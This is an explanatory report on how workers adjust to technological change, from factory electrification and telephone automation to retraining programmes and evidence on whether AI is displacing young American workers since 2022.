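### Why older workers moved into factories but not into computing

*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares two periods of technological change in the United States. Electricity and assembly lines raised demand for factory jobs such as machinist and toolmaker after 1900, and computers and communications technology raised demand for scientists, managers and instructors after 1980. The paper uses census records of men aged 16 to 64 and looks at men under 30 separately from older men.

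| | Factory technology, 1900–1940 | Computers and communications, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in the occupations that gained most | Rose quickly, from the first decades | Did not rise faster than elsewhere until after 2000 |
| Relative pay | Little change in manufacturing, 1900–1930 | Rose quickly in the 1980s |
| Employment response of younger men compared with older men | 21% larger | 124% larger |

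In the computer era, pay rose well before employment did. Employers seem to have wanted more workers straight away but been unable to hire them. If computers had simply spread slowly, pay and employment would both have risen slowly.

Older men may have moved into factories because the work resembled what they already did. To test this, Adão and colleagues described each occupation by its shares of manual, routine and cognitive work, and measured the distance between two occupations as

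D = Σ x × ln(x / x′),

where x and x′ are the shares of each type of work in the two occupations. Take an invented laboratory job that is 60% cognitive, 20% routine and 20% manual. Its distance from an office job with shares of 55%, 20% and 25% is about 0.01. Its distance from a factory job with shares of 20%, 30% and 50% is about 0.39. The occupations that gained from computers were much further from the rest of the economy than those that gained from factory technology. Among occupations with similar exposure to computers, the more distant ones had smaller gains in employment and larger gains in pay.

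In one model, the speed of adjustment depends on whether workers' skills transfer. If they do, existing workers move into the kind of work where an invention has raised pay. Otherwise, the pay gap stays wide and gives young people a strong reason to train for the new work. Employment in that work then grows only as young people replace workers who retire. For example, if 20% of existing workers do such work and 40% of newcomers choose it, the share reaches 30% after 20 years and 40% after 40 years.

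For their model to match the computer era, Adão and colleagues had to assume that higher pay did not draw older workers into the new jobs. When they assumed instead that a 1% rise in relative pay increased the relative number of existing workers in those jobs by 3%, the estimated welfare loss from slow adjustment fell by a third. When the transition is slow, most of the benefits go to later generations.

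The evidence leaves out women, whose employment changed greatly in both periods, and applies late twentieth-century descriptions of tasks to occupations in 1900. Other checks are reassuring, though. In all 17 rich countries studied, employment in computer-intensive occupations grew more among younger workers than among older ones.

How quickly workers adjust to AI would depend on which jobs grow. A clerk who starts supervising an AI system in the same office may need little new training. An office worker who has to become an electrician or a nurse would need years of training, and most people would not start that at 50. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) warn that AI could widen inequality between generations and slow productivity growth if workers lack the skills it requires.

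### The telephone operators

In 1920, operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a board. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed equipment that let customers dial for themselves. By 1940 this equipment had replaced most local operators in over half the network.

The company converted one city at a time, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could measure the effects of the switch to dialling. Lawrence, Massachusetts, for example, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,845 cities and towns of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched before 1940. They used family trees from a genealogy website to follow individual women from one census to the next, even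 if the women had changed their names on marriage. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

| Outcome for operators ten years later | Effect of the switch to dialling |
|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | 8 percentage points less likely |
| Still a telephone operator, if aged 26 or over at the start | 12–14 points less likely |
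| Working at all, if aged 26 or over at the start | About 7 points less likely |
| In a lower-paying occupation, among those still working | About 10 points more likely |

Older operators lost the most because they were the most likely to have stayed in the job. Few women of any age moved to other work in the telephone industry. In 1933 the US Women's Bureau published a survey of 78 operators who had lost their jobs. A year after the switch, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, but many had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

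Young women who started work after the switch did much better. AT&T hired mostly white, American-born women under 25 as operators, and the number of them in those jobs immediately fell by 50–80%, but the share of this group with jobs did not change. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share in restaurants rose by 0.81 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.52 points. Women in their early twenties tended to find secretarial work, which paid about as well as the switchboard, while teenagers more often went into restaurants, which paid less.

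Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross see this as new work that businesses created because capable young women were available. They found no sign that wages fell or that the young women took jobs from others. However, the data cannot rule out a 10% change in wages in either direction, or entirely rule out a fall in employment as large as the number of operator jobs lost.

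When machines replaced switchboard operators, other jobs absorbed young women entering the workforce less well in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression. This matters for AI, which affects many occupations at once, including the secretarial work that young women turned to in the 1920s. The switchboard machines replaced a single occupation that employed only about 2% of working women.

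### Losing a job after its skills have changed

The operators' occupation nearly vanished, but workers can also be shut out of an occupation that survives. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. Employers still advertise jobs in the worker's old occupation, but these require skills the worker never learned, so the worker takes a lower-paid job in another occupation that uses the old skills.

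The Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss* measures technological change by how much more often online job advertisements in each occupation asked for computer and software skills in 2017 than in 2007. It compares this measure with a survey of people who had lost their jobs. Their earnings fell furthest in the occupations where requirements had changed most, mainly among people who left the occupation. The measure covers only computer skills and does not directly capture the effects of AI. Workers who kept their jobs may have learned the same software gradually from colleagues.

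This is the clearest evidence of how much workers can lose out when the skills a job requires change but its title stays the same. Employment figures for the occupation can miss these losses.

Leonid Kogan and co-authors linked inventions to the occupations whose tasks they resembled and followed workers' earnings. Older, less educated and better-paid workers lost the most earnings after a related invention. Better-paid workers probably lose more because their pay depends on expertise that the invention makes less scarce. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, attributes most of displaced workers' losses to lower pay in the next job rather than to time out of work.

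### Wage insurance and training after job loss

Much of the best American evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Participants received unemployment benefits for longer, usually on condition that they trained for new work. Those aged 50 or over could instead choose *wage insurance*, which required no training and paid up to half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one for up to two years. Someone who went from a $40,000 job to a $32,000 one could receive up to $4,000 a year.

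Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used records of 76,500 workers to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. The rules for disability benefits also loosen at 50, so they subtracted the change at that age among workers the government had turned down for the trade programme. Over four years, workers eligible for wage insurance spent 1.26 fewer quarters out of work and earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630. The government's savings on unemployment benefits and extra tax revenue together exceeded what it paid out.

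*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that 72% of economists support AI-focused retraining. It cites the workers' gains as an effect of the trade programme in general, but the workers who gained were those who could skip the training. Wage insurance helped them cope with lower pay and return to work sooner, but it did not give them new skills, and they were no more likely than others to change industry or find a better employer.

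Training under the same programme also raised earnings temporarily. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some approved more applications than others. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022) used this difference to compare otherwise similar people among 300,000 workers. Over ten years, those whose applications succeeded earned $50,000 more in total. The study attributes the lasting part of the gains to training rather than to the longer benefits, but the annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year, so someone who retrained this way at 35 might need to do so again at 45.

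The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites four earlier evaluations that judged the programme ineffective, including one from 2012, and argues that Congress should end it. The 2012 evaluation compared participants with similar-looking non-participants, so hidden differences between the groups could have distorted the result. The more favourable study is stronger because it compares strict and lenient investigators, which avoids most of that problem. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of workers in Virginia, suggests that training and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects.

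### General programmes and training for one industry

Most Americans who seek public help finding work use programmes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which offer job-search help and some training. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, examined over 23 million records from 2017 to 2023. Participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Their wages often recovered, but people usually seek help when their earnings are unusually low, so some of those wages would have recovered without the programmes.

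Very few participants received formal retraining, so these results are a poor test of what good training could do. Apprenticeships and partnerships with private employers had the highest success rates.

Randomised trials also support training that prepares people for a specific industry, such as health care or information technology. A lottery decides which applicants get a place, so any later difference in earnings between those who got one and those who didn't is likely to come from the course. Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg reviewed several trials in 2022 and found that these programmes raised low-paid workers' earnings by more than 10%. But the programmes chose applicants carefully and trained them for jobs that employers were trying to fill. A laid-off accountant in a town with few vacancies has neither advantage, and older people generally gain less from training.

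### Retraining workers exposed to AI

In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues used records of 1.9 million periods of publicly funded job training between 2012 and 2024 to compare each trainee with a similar person who had received only help with job search. Among people from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. The gains came mainly from moving into less exposed occupations rather than from learning to work with AI.

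The first version of the study, from 2025, found that people who trained for AI-intensive work gained 29% less than exposed workers who took more general training. It classed 25–40% of occupations as "AI retrainable", meaning that workers who left them for more AI-intensive jobs earned more, according to the abstract on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2025). Together, the two versions suggest that retraining has worked better for moving workers away from jobs exposed to AI than for preparing them to work with it.

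This result may not apply to other workers or at other times. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the trainees from highly exposed jobs were most often customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, so the study provides little evidence about programmers or lawyers. The gains were largest when employers were short of staff, and moving to a less exposed occupation helps only until AI or robots can do that work too.

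### How fast AI would have to change work to outrun turnover

A change in the skills that work requires can happen almost entirely through retirement if it takes 40 years, as the shift to computing roughly did. If the change takes 20 years, at least half of the workforce has to adjust in mid-career, and if it takes ten, three-quarters do. If employers hire no one, retirement can shrink an occupation by about 2.5% of its original number of jobs each year. If the number of jobs falls faster than that, some people who would have stayed have to leave.

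This arithmetic assumes that skills change once. AI may keep changing them, so that young people's training also goes out of date. Suppose the expertise for a job lasts H years before a worker must retrain. Over a 40-year career, each worker would then need 40/H − 1 rounds of retraining, and only H/40 of workers would still be relying on their first training. The last column applies this to an American workforce of 160 million.

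| Years that expertise lasts | Workers still relying on their first training | Rounds of retraining per career | People retraining each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 1 | 4 million |
| 10 | 25% | 3 | 12 million |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7 | 28 million |

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues studied 1.9 million periods of training, or about 146,000 a year. If expertise lasted ten years, the United States would need around 80 times as many each year. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because employers would provide much of the training and some of it might take days rather than months. But workers who have to change occupation usually cannot rely on their old employer to pay for retraining.

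Nobody has measured how long expertise lasts in jobs that use AI. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) uses American survey and training data to model the speed of AI adoption against an economy's limited capacity to adjust. The older evidence is mixed. Pay premiums for new technical specialties seem to take decades to fade, while the gains from trade retraining disappeared within ten years. AI's abilities are improving far faster than one generation of workers replaces another, but firms have been slower to use them, and the speed at which firms adopt AI determines when employers stop paying for a worker's skills.

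### When there are too few jobs to retrain for

Retraining can move people into jobs where employers need them, but it cannot create demand for their work. Suppose a town employs 1,000 care workers at $20 an hour, and employers there will spend the same total on care whatever the wage. If AI displaces 100 clerks and all of them retrain as care workers, the same $20,000 an hour is split among 1,100 people. The clerks have jobs again, but the wage for all care workers falls to about $18.18. If the town's spending on care grows by 10% at the same time, the wage can stay at $20.

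Studies of individual programmes compare people who got help with people who did not, so they cannot detect the cost to others competing for the same jobs. Hyman, Kovak and Leive warn that the effects of wage insurance could change if it covered many more workers. Young women who would once have become telephone operators found other work because offices and restaurants were hiring, but fewer of them did so when the Depression reduced demand across the economy.

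If AI lowered demand for nearly all human work, governments would have to support incomes in other ways. Karger and colleagues summarise a 2022 work by Korinek and Juelfs, who argue for gradually moving from benefits that depend on work to unconditional income support. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* likewise suggests direct payments for people who would not benefit from training. Wage insurance would not be enough, because it pays only people who have found another job.

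## How researchers tell AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them

No official statistic records whether AI has helped a worker or replaced one, so researchers infer this from ratings of what AI could do, records of how people use it, tests of AI on whole projects, and what firms report. The same occupation can look safe by one measure and threatened by another.

### Exposure scores

The table applies the exposure scale of Eloundou and colleagues to an invented bookkeeping job, with ratings chosen for illustration.

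| Task | Could an LLM halve the time? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Draft letters about late payments | Yes, on its own | 1 |
| Answer customers' emails about bills | Yes, on its own | 1 |
| Enter invoices into the accounts | Only with extra software | 0.5 |
| Reconcile the accounts with bank statements | Only with extra software | 0.5 |
| Take cash to the bank | No | 0 |

The scores add up to 3, so the job's exposure is 3/5, or 0.6. If the firm installed the extra software, the two half points could reasonably count in full, raising exposure to 0.8. Actual studies apply this method to thousands of O\*NET tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use ratings made by GPT-4, a 2023 language model, and sort occupations into five groups from least to most exposed.

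An exposure score of 0.6 does not measure whether AI will help or replace the bookkeeper. Drafting letters scores 1 whether the bookkeeper spends the saved time chasing more debts or the firm cuts the job to four days a week. Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, and any of these differences could explain why their employment changed. Brookings lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers.

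Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report, part of a series on how people use Claude, gives a narrower measure. It counts the tasks people bring to Claude and weights them by how often Claude succeeds and how important each task is to the job. By this measure, Claude can do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects.

The report also estimates what would be left of a job if the tasks people do with Claude disappeared. Travel agents would lose complex planning but still sell tickets and collect payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping but still negotiate contracts. Like Autor and Thompson's expertise measure, this shows whether the expertise a job requires would rise or fall, as well as by how much. But it assumes that workers stop doing these tasks, and many of the tasks remain part of the job.

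### Rating tasks as substitution or augmentation

Some researchers make the distinction when they rate tasks. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to rate 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. The model assessed whether existing technology, including robots and simple software as well as AI, could feasibly take over a meaningful share of each task's labour in that economy. It then labelled each exposed task as substitution, augmentation, or both with neither clearly dominant.

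Roughly 45% to 55% of exposed tasks received the rating "both", so for about half of them the rating doesn't settle whether AI would help workers or replace them. Among the rest, substitution was more common than augmentation in every country.

The ratings also show that American scores can be very inaccurate for other countries. In low-income economies, 43.2% of tasks counted as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. A task that is easy to automate where firms keep digital records may be impractical to automate where they keep paper ones.

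Garg and colleagues checked the ratings by using them to predict which technologies firms had adopted. Country-specific scores predicted adoption better than fixed ones in 11 of the 12 countries in one survey. This is good evidence for the exposure estimates, but it doesn't test whether employment later fell in tasks labelled "substitution".

### Sorting conversations with Claude

Researchers can use records of what people ask AI to do instead of judgements about what it could do. Anthropic's index sorts conversations into five patterns and classes each pattern as automation or augmentation.

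| Pattern | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, such as translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Asks for a result, then for changes, such as a more casual email | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on a task with Claude over several rounds | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

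The next table gives the shares for chat. The February 2026 figures come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). Some conversations fit neither group.

| Month | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% |

Businesses and developers can also build Claude into their own software through an *application programming interface* (API), often with nobody reading each reply. In September 2025, Anthropic estimated that automation made up 77% of this use, compared with about half of chat use.

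According to Anthropic's March 2026 report, the automated share of API use fell sharply between November and February. This may not mean businesses were automating less. PPC Land, a trade publication, attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had also come to supply much of the API traffic, and it splits one coding job into many small requests that Anthropic counts separately. Meanwhile, automated sales outreach and automated monitoring of financial markets each at least doubled their share of API use.

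The swings in chat are hard to interpret too. Each figure comes from about a week of conversations. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude in late 2025. A wave of sign-ups could also raise the automated share without anyone changing their habits, because newer users gave Claude directive tasks in 38.1% of conversations, against 29.4% for people who had joined at least six months earlier.

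Anthropic's June 2026 report rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. A typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The same post could therefore count as augmentation in chat or Cowork and automation in Claude Code. If people keep moving from chat to agents, the share of use counted as automation will tend to rise even if they ask for the same things.

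### What the labels miss

The measured split between augmentation and automation depends heavily on how researchers classify feedback loops, in which a user keeps returning to the AI to get a task done. In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) analysed Anthropic's data on 3,364 tasks and concluded that 78.7% of interactions were augmentation. That figure includes feedback loops, which made up 32.5% of interactions. Anthropic counts them as automation, which lowers augmentation to about 46% and makes automation the majority. Someone who asks Claude three times to fix an email is supervising it, which might count as collaboration, but is adding little of their own work. The data don't show which classification is right.

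Collaborative use of AI can also reduce the number of workers a firm needs. Suppose ten analysts each write 10 reports a week, and with Claude's help each writes 12.5. If the firm still wants 100 reports, it needs only eight analysts, even though all their conversations with Claude would count as augmentation.

Something similar may be happening inside Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that staff produced more code and closed more sales per person as they adopted AI agents, while junior technical posts became a smaller share of the company's hiring. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, likewise describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. The companies often got the most value by reorganising jobs around AI, and labelling individual conversations cannot capture that change.

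Anthropic itself sometimes infers too much from the conversations. Work in the highest-paid third of occupations involved 1.53 times as many turns by the user, and 1.34 times as much output from Claude per turn, as work in the lowest-paid third. Anthropic's June report suggests that this looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it. But these figures show only that the user stayed involved, and one user may now do work that previously took two people.

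Automated use is not necessarily bad for the person doing it. The June report links a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to their conversations. Of these users, 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable, and the share was higher among those who used Claude in more automated ways. That group was also more optimistic about pay and finding a new job. These views may be wrong, and people who like AI are more likely to delegate to it. More than half of the respondents worked in computing or management, and the survey could easily have missed people who had already lost a job to AI.

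The index covers only one company's customers. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude chats in February 2026, while those occupations provide about 4% of American jobs. Claude also classifies each conversation and judges whether it succeeded. The data leave out what happens outside the conversation, so a request to "draft this contract" looks like automation even if a lawyer then spends two hours rewriting the draft.

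Despite these faults, the labels may be somewhat informative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people used Claude for automation. Their main results rely on labels released in March 2025, which cover only the consumer chatbot and predate most use of AI agents.

### Tests on whole projects

Exposure and usage data cover separate pieces of work, while the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

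A rise of this size can turn a useless tool into a useful one. Suppose a project takes a freelancer ten hours and a client can check the AI's attempt in one. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer as before. The expected human time is

1 + (1 − pass rate) × 10 hours.

Suppose a project takes a person 10 hours and checking the AI's attempt takes one hour. If the person tries the AI first and redoes the projects it fails, the average human time per project is 10.75 hours at a pass rate of 2.5%, which is longer than working without the AI. At a pass rate of 41.3%, the average is 6.87 hours, or 31% less than working without it. Trying the AI first saves time only when the pass rate is above 10%, the ratio of checking time to working time.

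The index is stronger evidence of replacement than an exposure score, because a project that passes needs no professional. It is weaker evidence about whole occupations, because a freelance client has already decided what they want and separated the project from the rest of the business. A designer on a company's staff also helps colleagues work out what they need and is responsible for the result. The index therefore tests what Garicano and colleagues call weak bundles. AI could pass nearly every project in one field and almost none in another, so an average of 41.3% does not mean it can do 41.3% of each freelancer's work.

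Pass-or-fail scoring also misses the value of flawed work that a person could fix. If a freelancer could repair a failed attempt in three hours, the AI would have saved most of the work, yet the attempt would score zero on the index, the same as a worthless one. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes benchmarks that measure what people and AI achieve together. It argues that benchmarks influence which systems researchers build, so testing AI alone pushes them towards systems that work alone. Even with such benchmarks, researchers would need data about demand to show how many people employers would want.

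### Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't

Surveying firms seems the most direct way to find out whether AI helps workers or replaces them, but the answers are ambiguous. In a Census Bureau survey, 44% of American firms that had adopted AI said it supplemented an employee's work, but some of them may also have needed fewer employees. Brookings warns that executives also have reasons to overstate AI's role. Blaming AI for a hiring freeze is easier than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic.

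Another approach compares firms that use AI with firms that do not, but the two groups may already differ in other ways. If fast-growing firms are quicker to buy AI, it will appear to create jobs that they would have added anyway. It will also appear to cause job cuts if firms buy it because they already plan to cut costs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out two further problems. Firms may change their hiring in anticipation of adopting AI, and adoption by one firm can affect others.

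The last problem is that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can make a net loss of jobs look like a gain. If two rival firms have 100 workers each and one adopts AI, it might win customers from the other and grow to 110 workers while its rival shrinks to 85. The adopter then has 25 more workers than its rival, but the two firms together have lost five jobs.

Job advertisements are useful for detecting changes in skills because employers describe what they want in them. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. Advertisements are less reliable for counting jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Wiles and Horton in which AI led employers to post more advertisements with less intention of hiring. If writing an advertisement takes almost no effort, a rise in their number may be weak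 evidence of demand for workers.

### Two verdicts on customer service

The measures can disagree widely about customer service representatives. Jadhav and Danve gave four language models 263 written tasks covering the 35 skills in O\*NET and scored each skill from 0 to 100. The models did best at mathematics (73.2) and programming (71.8), and worst at active listening (42.2) and reading comprehension (45.5). Jadhav and Danve therefore class communication skills as "AI-augmented". They say customer support staff use AI to draft replies faster, while people still provide empathy and calm angry customers.

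Anthropic's data, by contrast, suggest that AI is automating customer service work. Customer service representatives score 0.70 on its measure of how far Claude already does an occupation's tasks, second only to computer programmers among 756 occupations. Businesses run much of this work, such as answering questions about payments and bills, as automated API workflows. In its March report, Anthropic expects jobs like these to be more likely to change as AI spreads.

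The skill scores are the weaker evidence. Jadhav and Danve acknowledge that the models scored higher on hard tasks (61.0) than on easy ones (53.2) because the scoring rewarded long, structured answers. A good listener's reply may be short, so the method probably underrates AI at the skills that make customer service look safe. The four models were also well behind the best available at the end of 2026.

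Still, automated workflows show only that machines handle some enquiries. Suppose a call centre has 100 staff, AI resolves 40% of enquiries alone, and the rest take 25% longer because they are harder. The centre then needs 0.6 × 1.25 × 100 = 75 staff. If enquiries rose by a third, it would need all 100, and they would spend their days on the hardest cases. Neither Anthropic's data nor the skill scores include the number of enquiries or the time each one takes, so neither can show whether the centre cuts jobs or keeps its staff on harder work.

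## Employment and hiring since 2022

The American labour market as a whole shows little sign of mass job losses from AI. Unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026 and had stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% since March, although employers had added only about 45,000 jobs a month over the previous year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Since 2022, unemployment has risen about as much among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) as among those in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points), according to *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

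Researchers disagree mainly about people in their early twenties. Several sources show that fewer of them are getting jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but it is unclear how much of this decline is due to AI.

### Workers aged 22 to 25

The most widely discussed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. The August 2026 version of their study follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Those firms employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month.

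Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

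By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a model that adjusted for firm-wide changes. The gap has widened, but by less than it appears from the headline figures.

Firms have opened the gap by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which workers quit or lost their jobs fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and among young workers it fell at least as much in the most exposed ones. Most of the people affected were never hired, unlike AT&T's switchboard operators, who lost jobs they already had.

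Other American data also show weaker hiring. Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, to measure the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. The share starting in occupations not exposed to AI stayed at about 2%, while the share starting in the most exposed ones fell by about half a percentage point. The average rate of entry into exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022, a fall that is only just statistically significant. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

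Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also found a decline in employment only among younger workers. They attribute it mainly to fewer people going straight into a job from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate, and very little to layoffs.

There are some signs of layoffs in California. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite related work by the same team as suggestive evidence that college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI are losing them at a higher rate.

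In *1m+ missing jobs*, from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, Irwin and Brown (2026) estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million figure is a poor estimate of AI's effect because it extends a fifteen-year trend through a pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates. The fall of 700,000 does not depend on that trend, but the pandemic and higher interest rates could have caused it too.

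### Automation and complementary use by age

If AI is behind the gap, the gap should be larger where people use AI to do tasks for them than where they use it to improve their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's labels for conversations with Claude. For each age group, they related the change in an occupation's employment since November 2022 to three measures at once: how far people use Claude to automate the occupation's tasks, how far they use it to complement their own work, and how much they use it overall. The table shows, in percentage points, the change in employment associated with an occupation scoring one standard deviation higher on a given measure.

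| Age | Automation | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

Only the first two figures for automation and the last two for complementary use are statistically distinguishable from zero, the last only marginally. Newer labels, which include businesses' automated use of Claude, give similar results, with −8.4 for automation at ages 22 to 25 and again +2.4 for complementary use at ages 41 to 49.

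The study's best evidence that AI is involved is that hiring of young people fell mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. Higher interest rates could also have reduced hiring of young people, but there is no obvious reason why they would have done so mainly in those occupations. One possible reason that young people were affected more than older workers is that AI is better at what people learn from books than at what they learn on the job.

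The test depends on the accuracy of Anthropic's labels. Occupations with a lot of automated use may also share some other feature that has hurt young applicants. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped occupations by complementary use alone, the results with the newer labels were mixed.

### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth at firms with records going back to 2018, and allowed for other differences between the two groups.

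| Differences between occupations allowed for | Gap in employment growth at ages 22–25, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Scope for remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. With all three adjustments, the result is no longer statistically significant, and its margin of error runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 3.

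Whether to adjust for education is a hard choice. Young graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, in which case the smaller, adjusted figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI can do much of what a degree teaches, the adjustment removes part of that effect. The data cannot cleanly separate the two explanations, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% of workers with degrees. However, among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed also lost young workers, up to age 30, which suggests that problems specific to graduates are not the whole explanation.

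Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, their employment of young people rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It peaked in mid-2020 and then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 or so undid the pandemic boom, returning the exposed occupations to their 2018–2019 position by November 2022, and the other 17 or so came afterwards. A correction to pandemic hiring should have ended there, but the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall.

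Two other studies found that hiring in exposed occupations began to weaken after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The AI models of 2022 could also do little of a junior employee's work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the losses became noticeable only in 2024. SIEPR considers it plausible that other causes dominated around 2022 and that AI mattered more from 2024.

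Remote work is another possible explanation for the link between AI exposure and the hiring of juniors. It may make young employees harder to train, and the occupations suited to it tend to be exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that the link weakened greatly when they allowed for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the payroll records and found that the link remained. The results probably differ because the data do, and nobody has settled which data are better for this purpose.

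### How far the payroll results apply to the whole country

ADP's payroll records overrepresent large firms, manufacturers and occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared them with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, for 2022 to 2024. Among the youngest workers, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll records and 2.2 points in the survey, where it could easily be zero.

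| Sector | Gap in payroll records, points | Gap in national survey, points |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 |

The two sources agree closely on offices, where AI is used most, but contradict each other on schools, hospitals and government. The Census Bureau changed how it estimated immigration for the 2024 survey, which particularly affected the figures for that sector. Counting respondents without the bureau's weights raises the national gap to 4.7 points. Even so, the 19% figure can't be generalised to all young Americans. The payroll sample could also miss young people who found work at small or new firms outside it.

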